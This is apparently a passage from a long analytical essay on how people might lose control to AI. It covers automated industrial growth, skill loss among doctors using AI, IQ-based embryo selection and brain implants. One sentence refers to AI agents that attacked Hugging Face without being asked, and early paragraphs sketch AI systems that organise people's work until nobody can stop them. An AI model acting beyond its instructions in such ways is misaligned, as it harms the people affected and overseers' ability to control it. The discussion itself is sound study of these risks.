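Such jobs may well last longest in chip plants, which are among the most complex factories ever built. AI systems that could not replace their chips would slowly lose the hardware they run on. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle, since it is unclear whether money can make up for long lead times in such a complicated industry. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so builders could start new plants early and accept the wait. He admitted that he had not examined the question in detail and that a shortage might be hidden inside one of his broader industry categories.

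The reader seems right to press the point, because something that makes up a small share of total cost may still be hard to copy.

 Older kinds of chip would be easier to multiply, as another commenter suggested, and many robots could probably manage with them.

How much computing each artificial worker needs is also very uncertain. The estimate Binder uses for the human brain's computing power has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the doubling time at today's working hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. He concedes that if computing cost a thousand times as much, growth could slow a great deal until the technology improved.

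Energy constraints would slow growth but not stop it. Building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. If factories ran day and night on solar panels and batteries, Binder's estimate of the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 18. That estimate assumes only four hours of storage, which he agrees is too little, so the true figure would be higher. Metals would limit growth less, because mining is only about 1 percent of output and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment.

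### Who would want it, and who could refuse

Another of Binder's readers asked who would buy all these goods, since people do not need a new car every other day. There would be plenty of demand at first, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, rival states might keep building for military reasons, since a two-year lead in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. A third reader compared the situation to automated factories on an alien planet, which could keep expanding whether or not the native animals wanted the products. The reader who had asked about buyers objected that this describes a world in which people have already lost control. That seems correct, so the factories' growth cannot by itself explain how people would lose control.

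Governments could also ban the factories. Binder expects regulation to slow them but thinks a complete halt would be very hard to sustain, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed one would soon be far richer. If the United States refused and China did not, China would end up with a much larger industrial base. In the early years, though, every such economy would need advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, so a few governments could do a lot to delay the start. They would lose some of that power once automated factories could make those machines too. Rulers would also be tempted by full automation because they would no longer need citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

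### The missing mind

All of this assumes AI that can do any mental work a person can do, at a competitive cost. Binder says current systems are not close to this and his attempts to automate his job have failed. He does not claim to know whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. His calculation therefore gives the speed of an industrial explosion once it has begun, but is not evidence about whether or when one will begin.

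He also argues that an AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot, because controlling a machine from a distance is a remote job. He is right by that definition, but companies may build systems that can do nearly all office work and still control a robot's body badly. Programs can practise writing code millions of times a day and check the results automatically, while a robot learning to fit a pipe has to practise with a real pipe or a simulated one that may behave differently.

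If AI advances faster than robotics, Davidson and Hadshar's first stage could last for many years. AI systems would plan the work, and people would carry it out because they would still be more dexterous than robots. Those people would keep the power to stop working, but they might find it hard to use if the same systems also organised their shifts and hired their replacements, and no person understood how the whole operation worked.

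## AI in the clinic and doctors' loss of skill

The second condition can hold even when machines work exactly as intended, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. This could happen if people hand decisions over to machines, as Kaczynski expected, and then lose the ability to tell whether the results are still good. Medicine is a good place to look for early signs of this, because hospitals record what happens to patients and researchers can compare how the same doctors perform with and without AI.

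### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and removing them helps prevent it. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

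Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The centres then used it only on some days, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

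Before they had the software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true fall could be small. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change.

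The study cannot prove that AI caused the fall, because other changes that winter might have caused it. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not tell whether doctors had become less skilled or were hurrying. The largest falls were also at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and these may have been a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

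The results with the software switched on are another reason for doubt. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent, though that difference could be chance. If the doctors had only come to rely on the software, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before its introduction. A general change, such as busier clinics or different patients, would explain lower rates both with and without the software.

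### Did the skill come back?

In a letter to the same journal, under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered an interpretation of the findings that they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each image and more on making sure the camera sees every fold of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the old skill disappear. Their interpretation is milder than that of many readers, who took the study as proof that AI makes doctors worse. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and called for trials.

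Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since reported a Norwegian study in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori also worked on the earlier Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The team counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

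| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors did not lose skill. The inexperienced ones appear to have kept some of their improvement, but most of that disappears when the analysis adjusts for differences between the doctors, because the three who started with the lowest rates did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who expect to have the software back the next day may watch the screen less closely without it, then watch closely again once the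 software is gone for good. That would be a lapse of attention, which is much less worrying than a loss of ability.

The Norwegian result has weaknesses too. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it. The trial excluded the smallest polyps, which might be the ones less attentive doctors miss. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest loss of skill.

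A three-year study at a single centre, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. But doctors tend to improve over three years, which could hide some loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in the early detection of bowel cancer, calls the studies of lost skill inconsistent. It also reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

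### Breast screening in Sweden

AI can take over a large part of a medical task without making results worse. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a trial within Sweden's breast-screening programme that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software highlighted suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

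*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, brings together the trial's three sets of results. AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Some of the additional cancers might never have done harm, so the trial also had to count the dangerous ones that screening missed.

The final analysis, by Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and others (2026), therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, or roughly 82 cases against 93 among about 53,000 women in each group. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, the figure in AusDoc's headline, but the confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The trial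 was designed to show that AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did. AI-supported screening also caught a larger share of the cancers present, 80.5 percent against 73.8 percent, with no more false alarms. The trial did not measure deaths.

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so people kept the final decision. But most women no longer had a second human reader, and the remaining reader could see the software's marks. The MASAI trial did not test how well these radiologists would read without AI after years of using it.

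### Advice that is hard to check

People follow a machine's wrong advice surprisingly often, even when they can check it, as a radiologist can by looking at a highlighted spot. This tendency is called automation bias. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent for very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent for inexperienced ones. The fall would probably be smaller in a clinic, because real products make far fewer mistakes and no patient's health was at stake in the experiment. Automation bias can affect doctors on their first day with a machine, before their skills have had time to fade.

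A complete diagnosis is harder to check, because the doctor has to repeat much of the reasoning needed to make it. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases, and those without it scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 92. The doctors may have gained so little from using it because they could not tell when to follow its suggestions.

The trial used only six written cases, in which somebody had already gathered the facts. A doctor with a real patient has to find out what to ask, so those scores alone don't justify removing the doctor from diagnosis. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may well be better at diagnosis. That would strengthen the case for removing the doctor and make the models' mistakes harder for a doctor to spot.

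The Epic Sepsis Model is meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had not noticed how poor it was because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

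### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further by allowing a chatbot to renew prescriptions. State officials waived the laws that stood in the way, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). The chatbot, which belongs to a company called Doctronic, confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors.

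The AI in Utah's pilot may grant 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed, but it cannot start a new treatment. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that the pilot excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and anything the patient has to inject. Doctors were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the AI would handle that class alone.

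The published results cover the first five months of 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. They disagreed in about six or seven of every 100 cases overall. These disagreements do not show who was right, since two doctors may also disagree. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and doctors who see a recommendation before deciding may defer to it, as the radiologists did. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that the sample was small and that the state has begun an independent review.

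Doctors were still reviewing every recommendation when those results came out, because the pilot was in its first phase, although headlines described prescriptions without a doctor. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work". That may be true of the paperwork, but the results are little help in predicting what will happen once doctors stop reviewing the recommendations.

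*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wants the pilot halted. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News (*Paging Dr. Algorithm*) that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to judge whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, says the system makes more checks than a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". A trial that randomly assigned patients to the chatbot or a doctor, then compared side effects and hospital admissions, would test that claim much better than counting how often the company's doctors agree with the chatbot.

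### Depending on a machine and being ruled by it

A Polish hospital that disliked its detection software could switch it off. Its doctors might find fewer adenomas for a while, which would matter to some patients, but the hospital could retrain them or buy another product. The hospital depends on the software as people depend on calculators, without being subordinate to it.

Dependence on a machine is more dangerous when nobody can check it. People can check a machine without understanding how it works, provided they can count the results. MASAI's researchers could count missed cancers without knowing how the software arrived at its scores. The sepsis model went unchecked for a long time, but outside researchers could still use hospital records to show its flaws.

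Judging AI by its results requires a fair comparison, however, which loss of skill could spoil. After the Polish centres introduced AI, the detection rate was 25.3 percent with it and 22.4 percent without it, both below the same doctors' earlier 28.4 percent. If reliance on AI caused the fall, a trial that began after the doctors had got used to the software would show a benefit that the software had not brought. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has inflated the results of some earlier trials. After a generation, there might be no doctors left who had learned without AI, and so nobody to compare it with. The problem would be worse in an economy or a government, where people often disagree about what counts as a good result.

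To rule people, a machine would also need the power to impose its decisions and to stop people from removing it. None of these medical systems has that power. A patient in Utah can still go to a doctor, and the state grants its legal exemptions for only one to three years. The evidence from medicine therefore shows only that people depend on tools they can replace, and that they sometimes fail to check tools they could have checked. Going back would become harder if clinics stopped employing people to do the work. Oskowitz hopes to hand over more of that work, including ordering tests and analysing the results.

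Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off, and to audit doctors' performance with and without it. This would preserve doctors' skills and let hospitals keep measuring how much difference the AI makes. But the better the software becomes, the harder it will be to justify examining a real patient without it. Hospitals could use simulators instead, if they were willing to pay doctors to practise a skill they seldom used.

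## Choosing embryos for predicted intelligence

Doctors can keep their existing skills by practising with the software switched off, but people would need new abilities to keep up with machines. The fourth condition is that enhancement will not provide those abilities. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 Kian Sadeghi, founder of the New York company Nucleus Genomics, announced a product with the words "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." The product predicts the intelligence of embryos so that parents can choose which one to implant. If such a product worked very well but only some people could buy it, it might create the enhanced minority that Hawking feared.

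### What the companies sell

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and doctors transfer one to the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. A polygenic score adds up these effects to predict intelligence. Researchers estimate the effects by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results or schooling.

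Screening changes no DNA, so parents can only choose among the embryos they happen to have made. (Making a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, as NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) notes.)

Nucleus began scoring embryos in June 2025. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* gives the launch price as $5,999, and one customer told CBS News that she had paid about $10,000 (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*). The company's Vitruvian models, announced in September, cover 35 traits and diseases, including schizophrenia, breast cancer, baldness and IQ, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026). Stein's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that a competitor, Herasight, also screens embryos for height,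 longevity and IQ.

### Where the 14 points come from

Sadeghi said that Vitruvian could "optimize" an embryo's DNA for 14 IQ points, but parents who use it should expect about half that at best. A short formula gives the average benefit of choosing the highest-scoring embryo:

expected gain = (expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws) × (correlation of the score with the trait among siblings) × (spread of the trait among siblings)

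- The expected maximum depends on the number of embryos, *n*. If you draw ten numbers at random from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the largest will be 1.54 on average. With five draws it will be 1.16.
- The correlation measures how closely the score tracks real differences between brothers and sisters. Nucleus says its score explains about 19 percent of those differences, measured as variance, and the square root of 0.19 is about 0.44.
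- The spread is the standard deviation of IQ within a family. Test makers set it at 15 points for the whole population. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so half the variance lies within families, which makes the spread 15 ÷ √2, or 10.6 points.

The best of ten embryos should therefore gain 1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6, or about 7 points, over an average embryo from the same couple. The best of five should gain about 5.

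These results match the company's own. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, the company's whitepaper gives 14.3 points for ten embryos and 10.8 for five, but these are the expected gaps between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. Without scores, a couple would choose more or less at random, so the relevant gain is over an average embryo. That gain is half the gap, because the lowest score is on average as far below the middle as the highest is above it. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* puts the whitepaper's figure for this gain at about 7.2 points for ten embryos.

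The 7 points come from a calculation, and nobody has yet tested children born after this kind of selection. InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) reports an objection from the computational biologist Lior Pachter, who says Nucleus wrongly assumes that people do not choose partners of similar ability. When clever people tend to marry each other, families differ more from one another, and less of the total variation lies within each family. If siblings' IQs correlated at 0.6 instead of 0.5, for example, the spread within a family would be 9.5 points, and the estimated gain from choosing among ten embryos would fall only from 7 points to 6.4.

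An average gain is also a poor guide to how any one child will turn out. With a correlation of 0.44 between predicted and actual intelligence, the sibling with the higher prediction would be the more intelligent of the two about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of 6 points from choosing among ten embryos. It compares this with the average difference of 8 points between one person's results on two tests taken 30 days apart.

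### Why the estimate has doubled since 2019

In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated in the journal Cell that screening would add about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten. They paired people's DNA records to make imaginary couples and created ten virtual embryos for each, according to Live Science's *Will parents soon have the power to decide how tall or intelligent*. Their results imply a correlation of about 0.2 between score and IQ, so the score explained only about 4 percent of the differences between siblings. Nucleus claims a correlation roughly twice as high, which would roughly double the gains.

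Some of the improvement comes from larger collections of genetic data, and some comes from an adjustment for test error. Nucleus checked its score against a short reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a British research database. Because a short test measures ability imprecisely, the company estimated how well the score would predict ability if the test had no random error. That estimate is reasonable to want, since parents care about a child's ability rather than a single test result, but it makes the published 19 percent higher than the share of the variation in actual test results that the score explains.

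Scores can also seem more predictive than they are because parents shape their children's environment as well as passing on genes. Children of graduates may inherit variants that are common among graduates and also grow up with more books and better schools, so a score can predict success partly by indicating what kind of family a child comes from. Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*, written by a geneticist, argues that this has almost certainly grossly inflated the predictions. It certainly affects scores for schooling. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says that the latest such score explains about 15 percent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 percent among siblings.

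The objection is weaker against the newest scores for intelligence, because the companies tested them on siblings, who share a home. In *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, Herasight reports that its score explained 16.4 percent of the variance in test results in the UK Biobank. Independent academics had explained less. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) puts the best earlier result for unrelated people at 11 percent. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, Herasight found an association of about 0.45, nearly the same as Nucleus's 0.44. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) gives a similar figure and adds a second group of siblings. These similar results make a correlation in this range fairly believable, although both companies have a product to sell and relied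 heavily on the same British volunteers.

Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* estimates that selecting embryos with Herasight's score adds 6 to 9 IQ points. A couple would need about six embryos to gain 6 points and about twenty to gain 9, according to the formula.

Better scores would not add much more. Nucleus says its score captures about 62 percent of what common genetic variants contribute to cognitive ability. If it captured their full contribution, the correlation would rise to about 0.56 and the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 9 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the technology of 2016 and 2017, found the same limit. Including rare variants could raise that limit, but researchers need far more data to measure their effects.

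### What a couple would get

Few couples have ten usable embryos; a typical IVF cycle produces about five. The best-scoring of five has an expected gain of 5.4 points, but it may not lead to a birth. The couple would then try the second-best, with an expected gain of about 2 points, and then the third, with none. If each transfer had an even chance of success, the average gain would fall to about 3 points.

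The gain is smaller still for many people because of their ancestry. Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European descent. Most of the variants in a score are markers, which tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that has the actual effect. A marker that predicts well in one population can predict poorly in another, where it is often inherited with different variants. Herasight found that its score's correlation was 64 percent as large in African Americans as in Europeans. The gain from choosing among ten embryos would then be between 4 and 5 points.

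On 11 September 2026, a week before Sadeghi's announcement, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, the National Advertising Division, recommended that Nucleus change or withdraw several claims. It found that the company's evidence did not show that Nucleus could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ. The division also thought the advertisements overstated the accuracy of predictions for disease risk, height and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). It cannot order a company to change its advertisements. Nucleus said it would appeal.

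The watchdog's finding is compatible with a real average gain. If a score ranks two siblings correctly 64 percent of the time, the highest scorer of ten will often not be the cleverest, but will still tend to be above average.

Doctors' organisations object to the practice. In December 2025 two committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic screening "nascent and unproven" and said that clinics should not use it yet. They also said that choosing embryos for traits such as intelligence falls outside reproductive medicine. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has warned that the field is moving too fast on too little evidence. Some clinics offer the screening anyway, and a fertility specialist in Beverly Hills told CBS News that most of her patients who hear about it want it.

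### Many generations in a laboratory

Selecting once from a handful of embryos cannot raise anyone above the ordinary human range. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered a much more powerful method, which would repeat the selection over many generations without anyone being born in between.

1. Score a set of embryos and keep the best.
2. Take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
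3. Combine eggs and sperm from different embryos to make a new set.
4. Repeat, and implant an embryo from the final round.

A laboratory generation might take six months or less, so ten generations could take about five years. The table gives Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the largest possible gains in IQ. They assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which would require nearly complete knowledge of the relevant genes. Nucleus's figures imply a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the last column repeats the calculation with that number.

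| Selection | Shulman and Bostrom | With Nucleus's claimed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 |
| Best of 10, five generations running | under 65 | under 40 |
| Best of 10, ten generations running | under 130 | under 80 |

Selecting from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain. Repeating the selection over several generations increases it much more, because each round starts from embryos that already carry the favourable variants selected in the last. The gains shrink as those variants become universal among the embryos, leaving less variation to select from, so the multi-generation figures are upper limits.

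The missing step is turning human stem cells into eggs and sperm. Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues produced healthy mice from lab-grown eggs in 2012, but human cells have proved harder. In 2025 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs by a different method, putting the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg. The resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method also needs a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it would not supply enough eggs for repeated selection.

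Lab-grown eggs would not be enough. Researchers would also need to identify the variants that affect intelligence, because each generation reshuffles DNA and separates some markers from the variants they stand for, which would make a score less accurate. They would be combining more of these variants than any living person carries, and effects measured in ordinary people may not add up in such combinations. Errors in the cells could build up over ten rounds of culture. Researchers could find out whether the resulting people were healthy only by creating some and following their health over time.

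IQ measures a person's rank among other people, and fewer than one person in 100,000 scores above 165. The larger numbers, such as a gain of 130 points over the average, therefore have no agreed interpretation.

### The fear of a genetic ruling class

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi warned that inheritable genetic changes could split humanity into two species. The new species might regard ordinary people as inferior and fit to enslave or kill, or ordinary people might attack first out of fear. They therefore called for an international treaty against human cloning and such changes. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that people have equal rights because they share a human nature, so altering that nature in some people could give those people a claim to more rights.

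Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that enhancement was more likely to produce a continuum of differently altered people than two separate camps. He also pointed out that modern societies already give the same rights to people of very different abilities. This answers Fukuyama well on what the law should be, since nobody now loses the vote for scoring 85 on an IQ test. It is less reassuring about what a much abler group would do if it could change the law.

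Today's screening is far too weak to create such a group. Siblings differ by 12 IQ points on average, which is more than parents would gain by choosing the best of ten embryos. But small shifts matter more at the extremes. If average parents chose the best of ten, their child's chance of scoring above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 220. If 10,000 American children a year were born this way, about 46 would score above 145, compared with 14 without selection. Ordinary conception already produces nearly 5,000 such children a year in the United States, so the additional 32 would be too few to dominate the universities, let alone the government.

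The advantage would also fade if selected people married unselected people. Their children would inherit about half the genetic gain, and their grandchildren about a quarter. A ruling caste would have to marry within itself and select embryos again in every generation. At 7 points every 30 years, gaining 30 points would take more than a century.

Differences in wealth could widen this divide. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) says some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. But the families who can pay for screening already buy tutors and live near good schools, and a government could subsidise the test, as many subsidise IVF. Merchant is less worried about a genetic divide than about what screening might do to social institutions. For example, a school that asked for applicants' scores could create a privileged group even if the scores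 predicted little.

Repeated selection, by contrast, could produce people 60 points above the average. They would be as able as the very few most intelligent people now alive, and one country could have thousands of them. If a rich family or a state kept the method to itself, the fear Annas and his co-authors expressed would be reasonable. Even so, these people would begin life as babies in the care of ordinary adults, and they would need other people to grow food and run power stations until machines could do it.

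### A child born in 2027

A child conceived with Vitruvian's help and born in 2027 will turn 18 in 2045. OpenAI hopes to have its automated AI researcher in March 2028, when that child will be under 15 months old. If the company missed its target by fifteen years, it would still finish before the child turned 18. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for human-level AI is much later, 2050, but even then the oldest of these children would be 23, and the average one would have gained only a few IQ points.

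Repeated selection would come later still. If safe lab-grown eggs arrived in 2035 and ten generations of selection took five years, the first children would be born in about 2041 and grow up by 2059. They would keep the genes chosen before birth, whereas a company can replace an AI model within months of finding a better way to train one.

Embryo selection could therefore help people keep up with machines only if AI progress stalled for decades or somebody stopped it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has suggested using the time to make humans more intelligent. Without such a halt, most of the people who will have to deal with advanced AI have already been born, so embryo selection can't help them.

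## Brain implants and simulated brains

Unlike embryo selection, a brain implant could in principle help living adults. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 and, according to Vance in *The Merge*, believes that humans and machines will become one. Musk, who argues for such a merger, said the same year that people who did nothing to keep up with advanced AI would be like its house cats.

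1. AI systems will become far more able than unaided people.
2. A person whose brain could exchange information with an AI fast enough would share its abilities.
3. The slow connection prevents this, since people can only type or talk.
4. An implant could provide a much faster connection.

Kevin Warwick, who had earlier warned of rule by robots, had 100 electrodes surgically implanted in a nerve in his left arm in 2002. From New York, he used the implant to open and close a robotic hand in England over the internet. He predicted that people who refused such improvements would become a lower class, the chimpanzees of the future.

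### How an implant reads the brain

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When someone tries to move a hand, neurons in the brain's movement area fire in a pattern that depends on the movement, even if a spinal cord injury stops the signals from reaching the muscles. Electrodes beside those neurons pick up the spikes.

Software then learns what the patterns mean while the person attempts a series of known movements. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 40 times when the person tries to move right and 5 times when they try to move left. If it later fires 35 times a second, they are probably trying to move right. One neuron is unreliable because it also fires for other reasons, so the software combines signals from many.

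For typing, the person tries to move their fingers, and the software works out which keys they would have hit. For speech, the electrodes go into the area that controls the lips, tongue and voice box. The software estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model chooses the most likely words.

These systems mostly read attempts to move, but the line between such attempts and private thought is not sharp. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, found that silently imagined speech can also be read from activity in the movement area. Their software could pick up some of the numbers that people were counting in their heads. As a safeguard, they suggested requiring the user to think of a password before decoding starts.

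### The patients in late 2026

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, and more than 30 by late November. By then, the Food and Drug Administration had given it permission for its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial used to seek approval for a device. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the trial will enrol people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental and that the company has not announced how many people will take part.

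Musk had promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. About ten new participants in ten months falls far short of that, although the company may be making devices faster than it can test them.

Neuralink's participants include a medical student who uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day and a woman paralysed for twenty years who now makes digital art. In the first patient, some of the threads carrying the electrodes pulled out of the brain. Neuralink then changed its procedure. According to the company's own figures, 18 of the next 20 participants had a better signal, typing speeds reached up to 40 words a minute, and the device caused no serious harm.

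BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals, tested a brain implant for typing with two people who used it at home, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the faster typist reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 percent of words wrong. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* explains that this was the participant with the spinal injury, who could still speak. The system needed as few as 30 practice sentences.

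Speech implants are faster, but the fastest have made more mistakes. Stanford University's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes software that decoded words from the attempted speech of a woman with ALS. With a large vocabulary, it got about one word in four wrong. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card and colleagues, 2024) describes a later implant that got 97.5 percent of words right for a man with ALS, at about half the speed.

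Any of these results is a huge gain for someone who could not communicate, but the gain is in access to a computer. The medical student is no better at medicine than he would be with working hands. The best evidence that an implant can add a mental ability comes from memory research. Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, while epilepsy patients memorised images. They then stimulated the region with patterns based on each patient's own successful attempts, and scores on memory tests rose by about a third. Many of the patients already had poor memories, so this too may have been repair rather than an added ability. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at reasoning.

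### Ten bits a second

Musk claims in his third step that the connection is too slow, but two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology think the slow part is the brain. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Neuron, January 2025), Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 10 bits a second means choosing one of about a thousand possible actions each second.

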